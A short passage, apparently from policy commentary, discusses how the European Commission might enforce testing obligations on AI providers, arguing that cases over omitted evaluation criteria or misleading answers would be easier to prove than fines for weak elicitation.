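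The August requests came early enough to meet the campaigners' timetable, but a request is not a penalty. The Commission told Soares that it wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. There is a case for patience while the standards for good testing are unsettled, because a fine for weak elicitation would invite a long court argument about what the state of the art was at the time. Patience is harder to justify when a provider has left out its evaluation criteria or given a misleading answer, since the Commission could prove either from the documents. Those would be sensible first cases, and the Commission could bring them before its own test environments are ready.
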